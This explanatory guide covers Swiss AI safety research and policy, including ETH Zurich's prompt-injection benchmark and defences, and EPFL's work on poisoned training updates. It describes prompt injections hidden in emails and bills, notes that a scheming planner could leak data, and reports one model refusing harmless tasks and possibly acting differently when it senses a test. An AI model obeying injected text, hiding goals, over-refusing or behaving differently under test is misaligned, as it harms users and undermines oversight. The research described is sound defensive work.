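# AI safety research and policy advocacy in Switzerland

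## What should a newcomer know about Switzerland and AI safety?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or goals that their makers did not intend. In Switzerland, much of the relevant academic research happens at two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Foreign AI companies employ researchers in Zurich, and a few small nonprofits work on policy or help people enter the field. Geneva hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations. Switzerland has no general law on AI so far. It is not in the European Union, but the EU's AI Act still applies to Swiss companies that sell in the EU.

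### Safety, security and robustness

Much of the Swiss research relevant to AI safety goes by other names, so a newcomer who searches university websites for "AI safety" will miss a good deal of it.

An AI assistant asked to free up space on a family's computer might delete the photo backups because they are the largest files. This would be a small example of an AI safety problem, because the assistant followed the instruction in a way the family never wanted, even though nobody attacked it and nothing broke. Researchers worry about cases with more capable systems and higher stakes. The field also covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

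Machine learning security is the study of how learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail or leak data, and how to defend them. Suppose an AI assistant reads its owner's email. A stranger sends a message with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. That line is a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI agent reads and meant to make the agent follow someone other than its user.

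A system is robust if it still behaves correctly when inputs, data or participants are unusual or hostile. A car camera that recognises a clean stop sign but misses one that is half covered in snow is not robust. Robustness overlaps with security and safety. If someone had put stickers on the sign to fool the camera, the same failure would interest a security researcher, and if the car then drove through a busy crossing, people would call it a safety failure.

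Swiss academics mostly use the vocabulary of security and robustness. ETH Zurich's Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab, describes its subject as the "security, privacy and trustworthiness" of machine learning systems. It designs attacks that probe how badly a system can behave, with the stated aim to "understand and improve its safety". A funder may still classify such work as AI safety. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder, gives the specialism of the lab's head as security, privacy and robustness in its profile *Florian Tramèr*, but files his grant under a programme called AI Safety Science. EPFL uses different terms again, and its *Advancing AI* describes the telecoms company Swisscom as supporting "reliable, and trustworthy AI solutions".

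The most likely explanation is training, since researchers tend to keep the name of the field they trained and publish in. Tramèr, for example, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, with a dissertation on security and privacy in machine learning. Computer security also had its own conferences and customary ways of proving claims well before "AI safety" became a common label. This explanation rests on a few self-descriptions, though, not on a count of Swiss papers. Usage may also be shifting. The project list of the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme, includes an evaluation framework for "LLM Safety and Compliance" by Tramèr and an ETH Zurich colleague, Martin Vechev. A separate community already uses the safety label readily. *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026) announced a two-day event at ETH Zurich in November, with more than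 300 participants expected, after a one-day predecessor drew over 200.

### How Switzerland makes a law

Parliament elects the seven ministers of the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, and they make decisions collectively. The main parties share the seats, so Switzerland doesn't have a governing party and an opposition as Britain does. Each minister heads a department, and no department has sole responsibility for AI.

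According to the Federal Chancellery's guide *Artificial intelligence*, the Federal Office of Justice drafts the planned AI bill. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), in the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, prepares measures without legal force, such as voluntary commitments by industry. The Directorate of International Law, in the foreign affairs department, handles international AI regulation and works with the other two offices to bring it into Swiss law. The Chancellery sets requirements for the federal administration's own use of AI. The drafting follows from the Federal Council's decision, announced in *AI regulation* (2025), to ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention and amend Swiss law to fit.

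A law usually starts with the Federal Council, although ch.ch's *How do you make a law*, a plain-language guide from the Swiss authorities, notes that members of parliament, committees and cantons can start one too. A preliminary draft then goes out for consultation (*Vernehmlassung*), the formal stage at which cantons, parties and organisations comment on it. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure*, this stage is meant to let those groups help shape the decision and to help the government find out whether the draft is accurate, workable and acceptable to the public. Officials then revise the draft and send it to parliament with an explanatory report called a dispatch.

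Parliament has two chambers with equal powers: the National Council, which represents the population, and the Council of States, which represents the cantons. A committee studies a bill before one chamber debates it, and the other chamber then repeats both steps, often three or six months later. Both chambers must agree on identical wording. If they still differ after three rounds, delegates from each work out a compromise.

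Even then the text may not become law. Under Article 141 of the Swiss constitution, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can demand a popular vote within 100 days of the law's official publication. A simple majority of those voting nationwide decides this optional referendum. The same article covers treaties whose implementation requires new federal legislation, which seems to include the AI Convention. Changes to the constitution go to a vote automatically and need a majority of the cantons as well as a majority of voters.

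Passing a Swiss law can take anywhere from twelve months to more than ten years, according to the Federal Chancellery range cited in *How many steps does it take to pass a Swiss law?*, by Swissinfo, the country's international public broadcaster. The article attributes the delay to the complexity of the legislation and, arguably, to the breadth of consultation, which reaches 26 cantons, local authorities, business groups, trade unions and churches. It treats it as a matter of opinion whether the two chambers and the several official languages slow the process much further, though the chambers normally meet only four times a year, for three weeks at a time.

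On the AI bill, for example, the government took its decision in February 2025 and at first planned to open the consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late October, now gives spring 2027, as does Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). Parliament is therefore unlikely to receive a bill before 2028, and the referendum period comes after that.

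Swiss law is consensual in large part because of the referendum, which shapes legislation even when nobody calls one. Calling one takes 50,000 signatures, roughly one eligible voter in a hundred, which a large party or business association can plausibly collect. Drafters therefore have good reason to settle with likely opponents during the consultation. The parties in government are supposed to help by backing compromises that can survive a vote, though they do not always do so. The threat of a referendum is credible, since Swissinfo counts more than 220 referendum votes between 1875 and 2019, or about three every two years.

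A small AI policy organisation can submit a comment in a consultation, as can anyone else with an interest, and the government has to accept comments from nonprofits as well as from cantons. But a canton can also join seven others to force a referendum. A think tank with a handful of staff cannot threaten that, so it depends on the quality of its arguments or on allies who have votes.

Newcomers can also work through members of parliament. *Federal Assembly of Switzerland embeds trust at the heart of technology* (2026), an article by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments, reports that the Swiss parliament had dealt with over 500 parliamentary initiatives on AI by April 2026. None has yet produced a general AI law, so the figure presumably includes questions and motions as well as proposed laws. In autumn 2026, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National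 Council, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion directly on AI safety. It asks the government to use the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to begin work on a binding treaty on severe risks from the most capable AI. The government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

### Outside the EU, inside the Council of Europe

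The European Union and the Council of Europe are separate organisations, and confusing them makes Swiss AI policy hard to understand. They are easy to confuse because both use the flag with twelve gold stars, both have a parliamentary chamber that meets in Strasbourg, and two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, have names similar to the Council of Europe's.

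The EU is a union of 27 states that can make laws. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to adopt it. Switzerland is not a member, so it elects nobody to the European Parliament, and no Swiss minister votes when EU governments adopt a law.

The Council of Europe is an older and looser body of 46 states, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it. Switzerland has been a full member since 1963. The organisation cannot legislate, but its members negotiate treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The AI Convention is one of these treaties. Switzerland signed it in March 2025 but must still complete its domestic procedure to ratify it.

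| | European Union | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 states | 46 states |
| Is Switzerland a member? | No | Yes, since 1963 |
| Main AI text | AI Act | AI Convention |
| How the text binds | Directly, in all member states | Only in states that ratify it |

Switzerland deals with the EU through bilateral treaties, one subject at a time. A new package, the Bilaterals III, would update existing treaties and extend cooperation to electricity, health and food safety, but not to AI. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). All 27 member states still have to agree. In Switzerland, the Council of States has approved the agreements with amendments, leaving electricity for later, and the National Council has set aside six days for them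 in the session that runs until 18 December.

Swiss politicians are still arguing over which kind of referendum to hold on the EU deals. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that one National Council committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, in which a majority of cantons must also agree, while another voted 15 to 10 for an optional one. The choice could decide the outcome, because a package can win the national vote and still lose in most cantons.

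AI researchers have a stake in Switzerland's relations with the EU even though the package has no AI chapter. In June 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative to cap the population at ten million. Romy and Pisani (2026) observe in *Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU agreements remain uncertain* that the result eased the pressure without settling relations with Brussels. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, had opposed the initiative, citing a legal opinion that the cap would end free movement of people with the EU and shut Switzerland out of EU research programmes. The board had an interest in the result, but its dependence on foreign recruits is hard to dispute.

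### The federal universities

ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions, whereas the cantons run most other Swiss universities. Together with four research institutes they form the ETH Domain, which in 2023 had just under 25,000 employees, around 38,500 students and doctoral students, and more than 900 professors, according to the ETH Board's *2023 Annual Report*. Parliament sets the domain's funding limit every four years. It authorised roughly 11 billion Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to *Federal Council's Strategic Objectives for the ETH Domain*, a page from SERI, the state secretariat responsible for research. The Federal Council sets broad objectives, and the ETH Board divides the money. The priorities for this period include "digital transformation" but do not mention AI safety, so work on it depends largely on what individual professors choose to study. Under the *Federal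 Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology*, the federal contribution does not depend on what the universities raise elsewhere, so a foundation grant for safety research adds to their federal funding.

ETH Zurich hosts SPY Lab and Vechev's research on testing language models for safety and compliance. Its AI Center links researchers across departments. Some frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, also have Swiss offices, all of them in Zurich.

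EPFL, in French-speaking Lausanne, has its own AI Center and runs the Swiss National AI Institute jointly with ETH Zurich. The institute's first programme is the Swiss AI Initiative, which began in December 2023 with a 20 million franc grant from the ETH Domain and more than ten million hours of processor time on Alps, the national supercomputer. The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, an open language model that the two universities built. In an editorial in EPFL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the university's president singles out Apertus as the one initiative to mention from that year.

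### Geneva

Geneva housed the UN's European headquarters for decades before Switzerland joined the UN in 2002. The city is also the seat of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-UN body made up of national standards bodies. Both develop technical standards that can apply to AI. Geneva also has diplomatic missions, nonprofits and forums such as the Geneva Internet Platform, which offers research and training on digital policy. Hosting these organizations gives Switzerland access and lets it convene meetings, but the ITU's member states and ISO's member bodies make the decisions, and Switzerland is one of many countries represented in each. *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026), a promotional overview from the Swiss foreign affairs department (FDFA), treats this concentration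 of organizations as evidence that Switzerland shapes AI governance worldwide, but their presence alone is not enough to support that claim.

### Main actors

| Type | Actor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | ETH Zurich | Studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them; co-develops Apertus |
| | EPFL | Researches robust and trustworthy machine learning; co-develops Apertus |
| Companies | Google, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies | Employ researchers and engineers in Zurich |
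| | Swisscom | Partners with the Swiss National AI Institute |
| Nonprofits and events | Pour Demain | Advocates AI policy in Bern and Brussels |
| | Swiss AI Safety Days | Brings newcomers together with AI safety organisations |
| Government offices | Federal Office of Justice | Drafts the AI bill |
| | OFCOM | Prepares non-binding AI measures |
| | Directorate of International Law | Handles international AI regulation |
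| | Federal Chancellery | Sets requirements for AI use in the federal administration |
| Geneva bodies | ITU | Develops telecommunications standards as a UN agency |
| | ISO | Publishes international standards, including standards for AI |
| | Geneva Internet Platform | Provides research and training on digital policy |

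## What have ETH Zurich's security and robustness groups found?

Since 2024, Florian Tramèr's SPY Lab has put much of its effort into prompt injection attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to read messages or pay bills. An agent receives its user's request and the contents of the user's inbox as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between instructions and data. Tramèr says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at guessing which is which, but are "still very, very far from being reliable". The lab has produced AgentDojo, a test that measures the problem, and has developed a defence called CaMeL with Google researchers.

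### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive; a Slack workspace; a bank; and a travel agency. The accounts and messages are fake, so an agent can send money or delete files without hurting anyone.

An AgentDojo test begins with an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill saved as a text file. The agent must open the file, find the amount and the payee, and call the payment tool. In an attack run, the test also plants an instruction somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the bill itself, telling the agent to send money to the attacker. After the agent finishes, one piece of code checks whether the payee in the simulated bank has received the money, and another checks whether the attacker has received any. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed code over a second language model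 as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo measures an agent's usefulness and security separately, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score. The benchmark reports the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 attack tests (the office suite's 40 tasks and six goals make 240). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), by David Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, counts over 900 pairings. Some of the growth came from outside Zurich. The US Department of Commerce's data catalogue lists a modified AgentDojo with bug fixes and new attacker goals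 involving mass data theft, and the original now includes those goals. The fixes are decent evidence that other people use the benchmark seriously.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores, from October 2026. They split each workplace's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attack tests per model.

| Model | Version of the test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
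|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Original, 2024 | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original, 2024 | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | Original, 2024 | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multi-agent, 2026 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multi-agent, 2026 | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Multi-agent, 2026 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-agent, 2026 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This did not surprise them, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Command R+ is the clearest example, since almost no attack worked on it but it also failed three quarters of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 is an exception in the 2026 scores, as both the most useful model and the hardest to hijack. It completed 88.7% of tasks on the original single-agent test without attacks. Fable 5 completed 73.2%,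 which understates its ability because it often refuses harmless tasks.

In large-scale tests, attackers who adjust to their target have beaten every frontier model tried, so Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that fixed attacks of the kind AgentDojo ships with often greatly overstate the protection they give. AgentDojo's designers had anticipated this and meant it as a framework to which others would keep adding attacks. A defence should at least score low on the attacks already in AgentDojo, but a low score is only weak evidence that the defence works.

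### CaMeL

Most defences against prompt injection train or prompt a model to recognise malicious text. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is designed on the assumption that some malicious text will get through, and it limits what that text can do. Debenedetti, Tramèr and their Google co-authors presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison clearly explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

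1. A first model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything, whatever the email tells it.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email that a stranger could have written, so it carries that history with it.
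4. Before the reminder goes out, the software checks the address against a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes. Otherwise the software can ask the user.

The first two steps protect the plan. The planner never reads the email, so nothing in the email can add a step such as forwarding last month's invoices. Willison had proposed dividing the work this way in 2023, but the CaMeL team found that a malicious email could still supply a false address for Bob without changing the plan. The labels and policies in the last two steps are meant to prevent this.

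CaMeL is unusual because its guarantee comes from the ordinary software around the models. Willison points out that a filter that catches 99% of malicious emails still fails against an attacker who keeps trying until one gets through. CaMeL's rule that email text cannot add steps to the plan, by contrast, holds however cleverly someone writes the email.

Outside tests support the security claim. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the developers of a competing defence ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 629 attack tests, and none of the attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks, judged CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tried.

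It is harder to determine how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work, says CaMeL can still handle most of its intended tasks. SecureClaw's developers found that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for their own system. They had an interest in the comparison and used an adapted version of CaMeL, so 30% is probably too low as a general estimate of its completion rate. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence in their comparison on four of five models, though they were also testing a rival system of their own, ROPE.

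Part of the performance loss follows from the design. The planner has to write its program before seeing any data, which is impossible if the user says "do everything on the to-do list at this web address", since the steps are in the list. The planner must also know in advance what format each tool's output will have, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those descriptions to get reasonable results. On a second benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better planners seem to cope better without seeing the data, so the loss may keep shrinking.

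CaMeL leaves several things unprotected:

- **The content of an answer.** If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a dishonest listing can still talk the second model into recommending that hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues had described this limit of isolation in the AgentDojo paper, before CaMeL existed.
- **Badly chosen policies.** Someone has to write the rules about who may receive what, and keep them up to date. If the software asks for approval too often, users start clicking yes without reading. The CaMeL team acknowledges both problems, and Willison, with two decades in application security, admits to finding such policies hard to think through.
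- **Groups of agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that protecting each agent separately does not protect a system in which agents delegate to one another. Their extension keeps trusted instructions and outside data apart as they pass between agents. Across five models the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the extension.
- **Agents that operate a screen.** *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* extends the idea to agents that click through ordinary software. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts the basic cost at 1.88 times the text processing of an undefended agent, and at 6.57 times with an added layer of screen checks, which attackers could still get past.

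CaMeL's plans use a cut-down version of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a purpose-built language instead, because Python's flexibility makes it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

ETH Zurich researchers also contributed to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which draws a broader conclusion: general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. According to Willison, the 11-person team came from organisations including ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The paper recommends narrower agents, designed so that once they have read untrusted text, it cannot trigger a harmful action. This advice is awkward for companies that sell general-purpose assistants, but CaMeL's record so far suggests that it is right, since its strong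 guarantee came with a loss of flexibility.

### Identifying pseudonymous users

The SPY Lab also studies privacy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and the research training programme MATS investigated whether an AI agent can identify the person behind a pseudonymous account.

The researchers could not ethically test the agent on people who were hiding their identities, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about nine in ten of its guesses were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published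 in partly redacted form. By the researchers' own manual check, it identified 9 of 33 correctly and two wrongly.

The first result almost certainly overstates the danger to a careful user, because people who link to their LinkedIn page have not been trying to stay anonymous and their comments probably reveal more. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the rate of false identifications to stay low for real pseudonymous accounts. That holds only if the agent declines to name anyone when it lacks a reliable match, which is harder when the person it is looking for has left no findable trace.

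Even so, the finding about cost seems solid. A skilled investigator could already work out someone's identity from their employer, hobbies and home town, but it took hours, so few people were worth the effort. The search now costs a few dollars per person, so a government or a stalker can afford to run one on every user of a forum. The team withheld its agent and its exact prompts.

### Checking forecasts without an answer key

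Besides attacks, the lab studies how to evaluate a model's answers before anyone can check whether they are correct. If a model forecasts whether a treaty will be in force in 2035, for example, nobody will know whether it was right until long after the decision that depended on the forecast. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking whether a model's answers are at least consistent with one another.

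A model might give an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. If it bets at those probabilities, it should pay 0.70 francs for a contract that pays one franc if the event happens, and 0.50 francs for a contract that pays one franc if it does not. A bettor who sells it both contracts collects 1.20 francs and later pays out one franc, because exactly one of the two outcomes will occur, so the bettor is certain to gain 0.20 francs. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be wrong, and anyone can see this before the outcome is known.

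Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a general measure, in a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. Their bettor trades with a simulated market maker whose prices move with each trade, and the score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If the model gives an event probability *p* and its negation *q*, the score is

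−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This score is zero when *p* and *q* add up to one. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is about 0.043. The team counts a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and a model that answers 0.5 and 0.6 scores roughly 0.01. The logarithm penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but they score 0.057, more than five times the score for 0.5 and 0.6. That seems right, since confusing a 1% risk with an 11% risk matters more in practice than confusing 50% with 60%.

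The paper applies ten such checks. One requires that rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged. Another, on conditional probability, requires that the chance of a drought multiplied by the chance of a famine given a drought equal the chance of both. Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on eight language models, using questions with known answers from forecasting websites and news articles so that they could compare consistency with accuracy.

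More consistent models tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). Violations of the conditional probability check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. The plain negation check from the worked example was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 on one set and -0.36 on the other.

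The link between consistency and forecasting accuracy partly reflects general ability. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also tracked forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than those for the combined checks. The study tested only a handful of models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the better reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time.

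The team's most informative result came from a forecaster that corrected its own answers by betting against itself. It became more consistent on the checks used to make the corrections, but did not reliably improve on other checks or on real outcomes. Inconsistency is still good evidence that a forecaster has a flaw, but passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of them perfectly. That evidence gets weaker once developers train for consistency. The team has also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the correlation between consistency and accuracy holds over a longer period.

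### Certified robustness

Tests can find a neural network's failures but cannot prove that there are none. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has tried to prove that a network will not fail when its input changes slightly. In *AI2* (2018), Timon Gehr, Vechev and colleagues used a technique from program analysis to run a network on a whole range of inputs at once and track the range of possible outputs.

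For example, a tiny network takes the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2, and reports a stop sign if its output *y* is above zero. Its two internal units replace any negative value with zero. The question is whether dirt on the lens, changing each pixel by a limited amount, could make the network miss the sign. The table tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step.

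| Quantity | Pixels vary by up to 0.1 | Pixels vary by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| *x*₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| *y* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.7 | −0.1 to 2.3 |

With changes of up to 0.1, *y* cannot fall below 0.5, so the network will recognise the sign under all of the infinitely many combinations of pixel changes in that range.

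With changes of up to 0.2, the calculation no longer gives a guarantee, because the range for *y* extends below zero. The network is still safe, since the lowest value *y* can actually take is 0.3, when both pixels are at 0.4. The method reached −0.1 by combining the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₂ to be 0.4, with the lowest *h*₂, which needs *x*₂ to be 0, although a pixel cannot have both values at once. Plain intervals do not track that the two units share an input, so they include combinations that cannot occur. Vechev's group has spent years on more elaborate shapes that track some of these connections but require more computation.

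This slack is also the first reason the method has been hard to scale to language models. It builds up from layer to layer, and after dozens of layers the range can be so wide that it rules nothing out. A step in language models called attention widens the ranges further because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Gregory Bonaert, Vechev and colleagues got the method to work on networks of the same broad type as today's chatbots, but these were small and only classified text as positive or negative.

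The more fundamental difficulty is deciding what to prove about a language model. For an image classifier, researchers can try to prove that small changes to the input don't change the label, since a slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. But changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a prompt injection may add whole paragraphs, so a proof about small changes doesn't cover what an attacker does. A chatbot's answer has no single correct label either. Vechev's group also builds tests for language models, including COMPL-AI, which turns requirements of the EU's AI Act into benchmarks, but tests don't provide a guarantee. CaMeL does, by proving something about the program around the model rather than the model itself, which currently looks like the more practical approach.

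### Safe exploration

Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich works on systems that learn by trial and error when a mistake could break something. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by Yanan Sui, Krause and colleagues, describes a method for tuning such a system without knowingly trying an unsafe setting.

Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's controller, and a stability score below zero means a crash. The method starts from one setting known to be safe and estimates the scores of nearby settings, each with a margin of error. It tests a setting estimated at 6 ± 2 but not one estimated at 5 ± 7, because that score could be as low as −2. Each trial narrows the margins for nearby settings, so the set of permitted settings grows outwards.

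The guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a starting setting known to be safe, a measurable safety score, and an assumption about how abruptly that score can change between neighbouring settings. Engineers can often supply all three for a drone, but nobody has a single score that reliably falls before something goes wrong with a language model agent that has access to a company's files.

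### Who pays for the work

ETH Zurich's federal funding covers the professorships, but much of the research depends on grants. Schmidt Sciences supports Tramèr's work on guardrails against prompt injection through the programme it now calls Science of Trustworthy AI. The money paid for researchers' time and computing, and Tramèr says the funder's questions during the application improved the project. He has also received research awards from Google and Amazon. The Swiss National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety, supported him as a doctoral student.

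AgentDojo had no dedicated grant, but Debenedetti held a fellowship from armasuisse Science and Technology, part of the federal defence procurement office, and his co-author Jie Zhang had a Swiss National Science Foundation grant. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, funded part of the forecasting research. Vechev and Krause have both held grants from the European Research Council, an EU body, which is one reason these groups care about Switzerland's access to EU research programmes.

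No single funder appears to control the groups' research agenda. Their ties to industry deserve more attention, because Google helped design CaMeL and sells the kind of agents that CaMeL is meant to protect. Nothing in the published results suggests that these ties distorted them, and outside tests of CaMeL are valuable partly because they settle the question without relying on Google's own claims.

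### Does security research miss a model's own goals?

Many people who worry about advanced AI are more afraid of the model itself than of hackers. Training might give it goals its developers never intended, and it might learn to hide them. On this view, research on prompt injection is useful for computer security but doesn't address the main danger.

Ma and colleagues state that they trust the model and treat only the data as hostile, and CaMeL likewise relies on a trusted planner. If the planner had the goal of leaking a file, it could write the leak into the plan, and the software would run it. On the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* page, Tramèr describes his aim as reducing long-term threats to the safety and privacy of users. That aim is broad enough to include threats from models with their own goals, but none of the studies above looks for such goals or tests whether a model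 would deceive its developers.

Some of the tools would still help against a scheming model. CaMeL's policies apply to an action whether the model or an attacker initiated it. A rule that only the payroll department may receive salary data would stop a scheming planner as well as a hijacked one, as long as people write the rule and the model cannot change it. This is untested, since Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off in their experiments and the other evaluations tested outside attackers.

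Consistency checks address the worry more directly. Paleka and colleagues place them within scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. A model that lies about one forecast has to adjust every related forecast to match, and a checker may catch one that it failed to adjust. But a sufficiently capable model could keep its false forecasts consistent, and the experiment with the self-correcting forecaster showed that consistency can improve without the forecasts becoming more accurate.

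The objection is weaker when it treats a model's own goals as the only danger that counts. An agent that empties its owner's bank account by following instructions on a web page has done serious harm, even if it has no goals of its own. Both research programmes also have difficulty making tests that reflect real use. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Claude Fable 5 refuses harmless AgentDojo tasks because it associates the setting with attacks. If models behave differently when something looks like a security test, their scores are a less reliable guide to how they behave at work, whether the threat comes from a stranger's email or from the model itself.

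## What does EPFL contribute to robust and safe machine learning?

Rachid Guerraoui's group at EPFL studies attacks that happen while a model is being trained, unlike prompt injection, which targets a model already in use. In the setting they study, several computers train a model together, and some of them may be faulty or hostile. Researchers in distributed computing, Guerraoui's field, call a machine Byzantine if it may send the others anything, including deliberately misleading messages. Two of Guerraoui's co-authors have applied similar ideas to video recommendation algorithms. EPFL researchers have also helped build three benchmarks for robustness and misuse.

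### Why averaging fails

Suppose five hospitals want to train a model to read X-rays without sharing patient records. A central server sends each hospital the current model. Each hospital works out from its own records how the model's parameters should change, and sends this update back. The server combines the updates, changes the model and starts the next round. A real update has one number per parameter, often billions in total, but one number is enough to show the problem.

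The usual way to combine updates is to average them. If four hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth sends −100 because of a bug or an intruder, the mean is −19.2 and the model moves a long way in the wrong direction, whereas the median is 1.0.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one bad participant can control any weighted average of the participants' updates. For example, if four honest updates add up to 4.0, a fifth participant who knows this can set the mean to 5 by sending 21, or to any other value in the same way. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server knows whose weight to set to zero.

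Two cooperating participants can defeat a server that picks the update closest to all the others. One sends an extreme value that shifts the centre of the group, and the other sends a value at the new centre. The server could instead search every subset of participants for the tightest cluster, but the number of subsets grows exponentially.

The EPFL team's solution was Krum. If at most *f* of *n* participants are hostile, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. The server then uses the update with the lowest score. With five hospitals, one of them hostile, Krum scores each update by its distances to the two nearest others.

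| Update | Its two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (sent by two hospitals) | The other 1.0, and 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| −100 | 0.9 and 1.0 | About 20,382 |

Krum chooses 1.0. The extreme value has no effect on the honest scores, because it is nobody's near neighbour.

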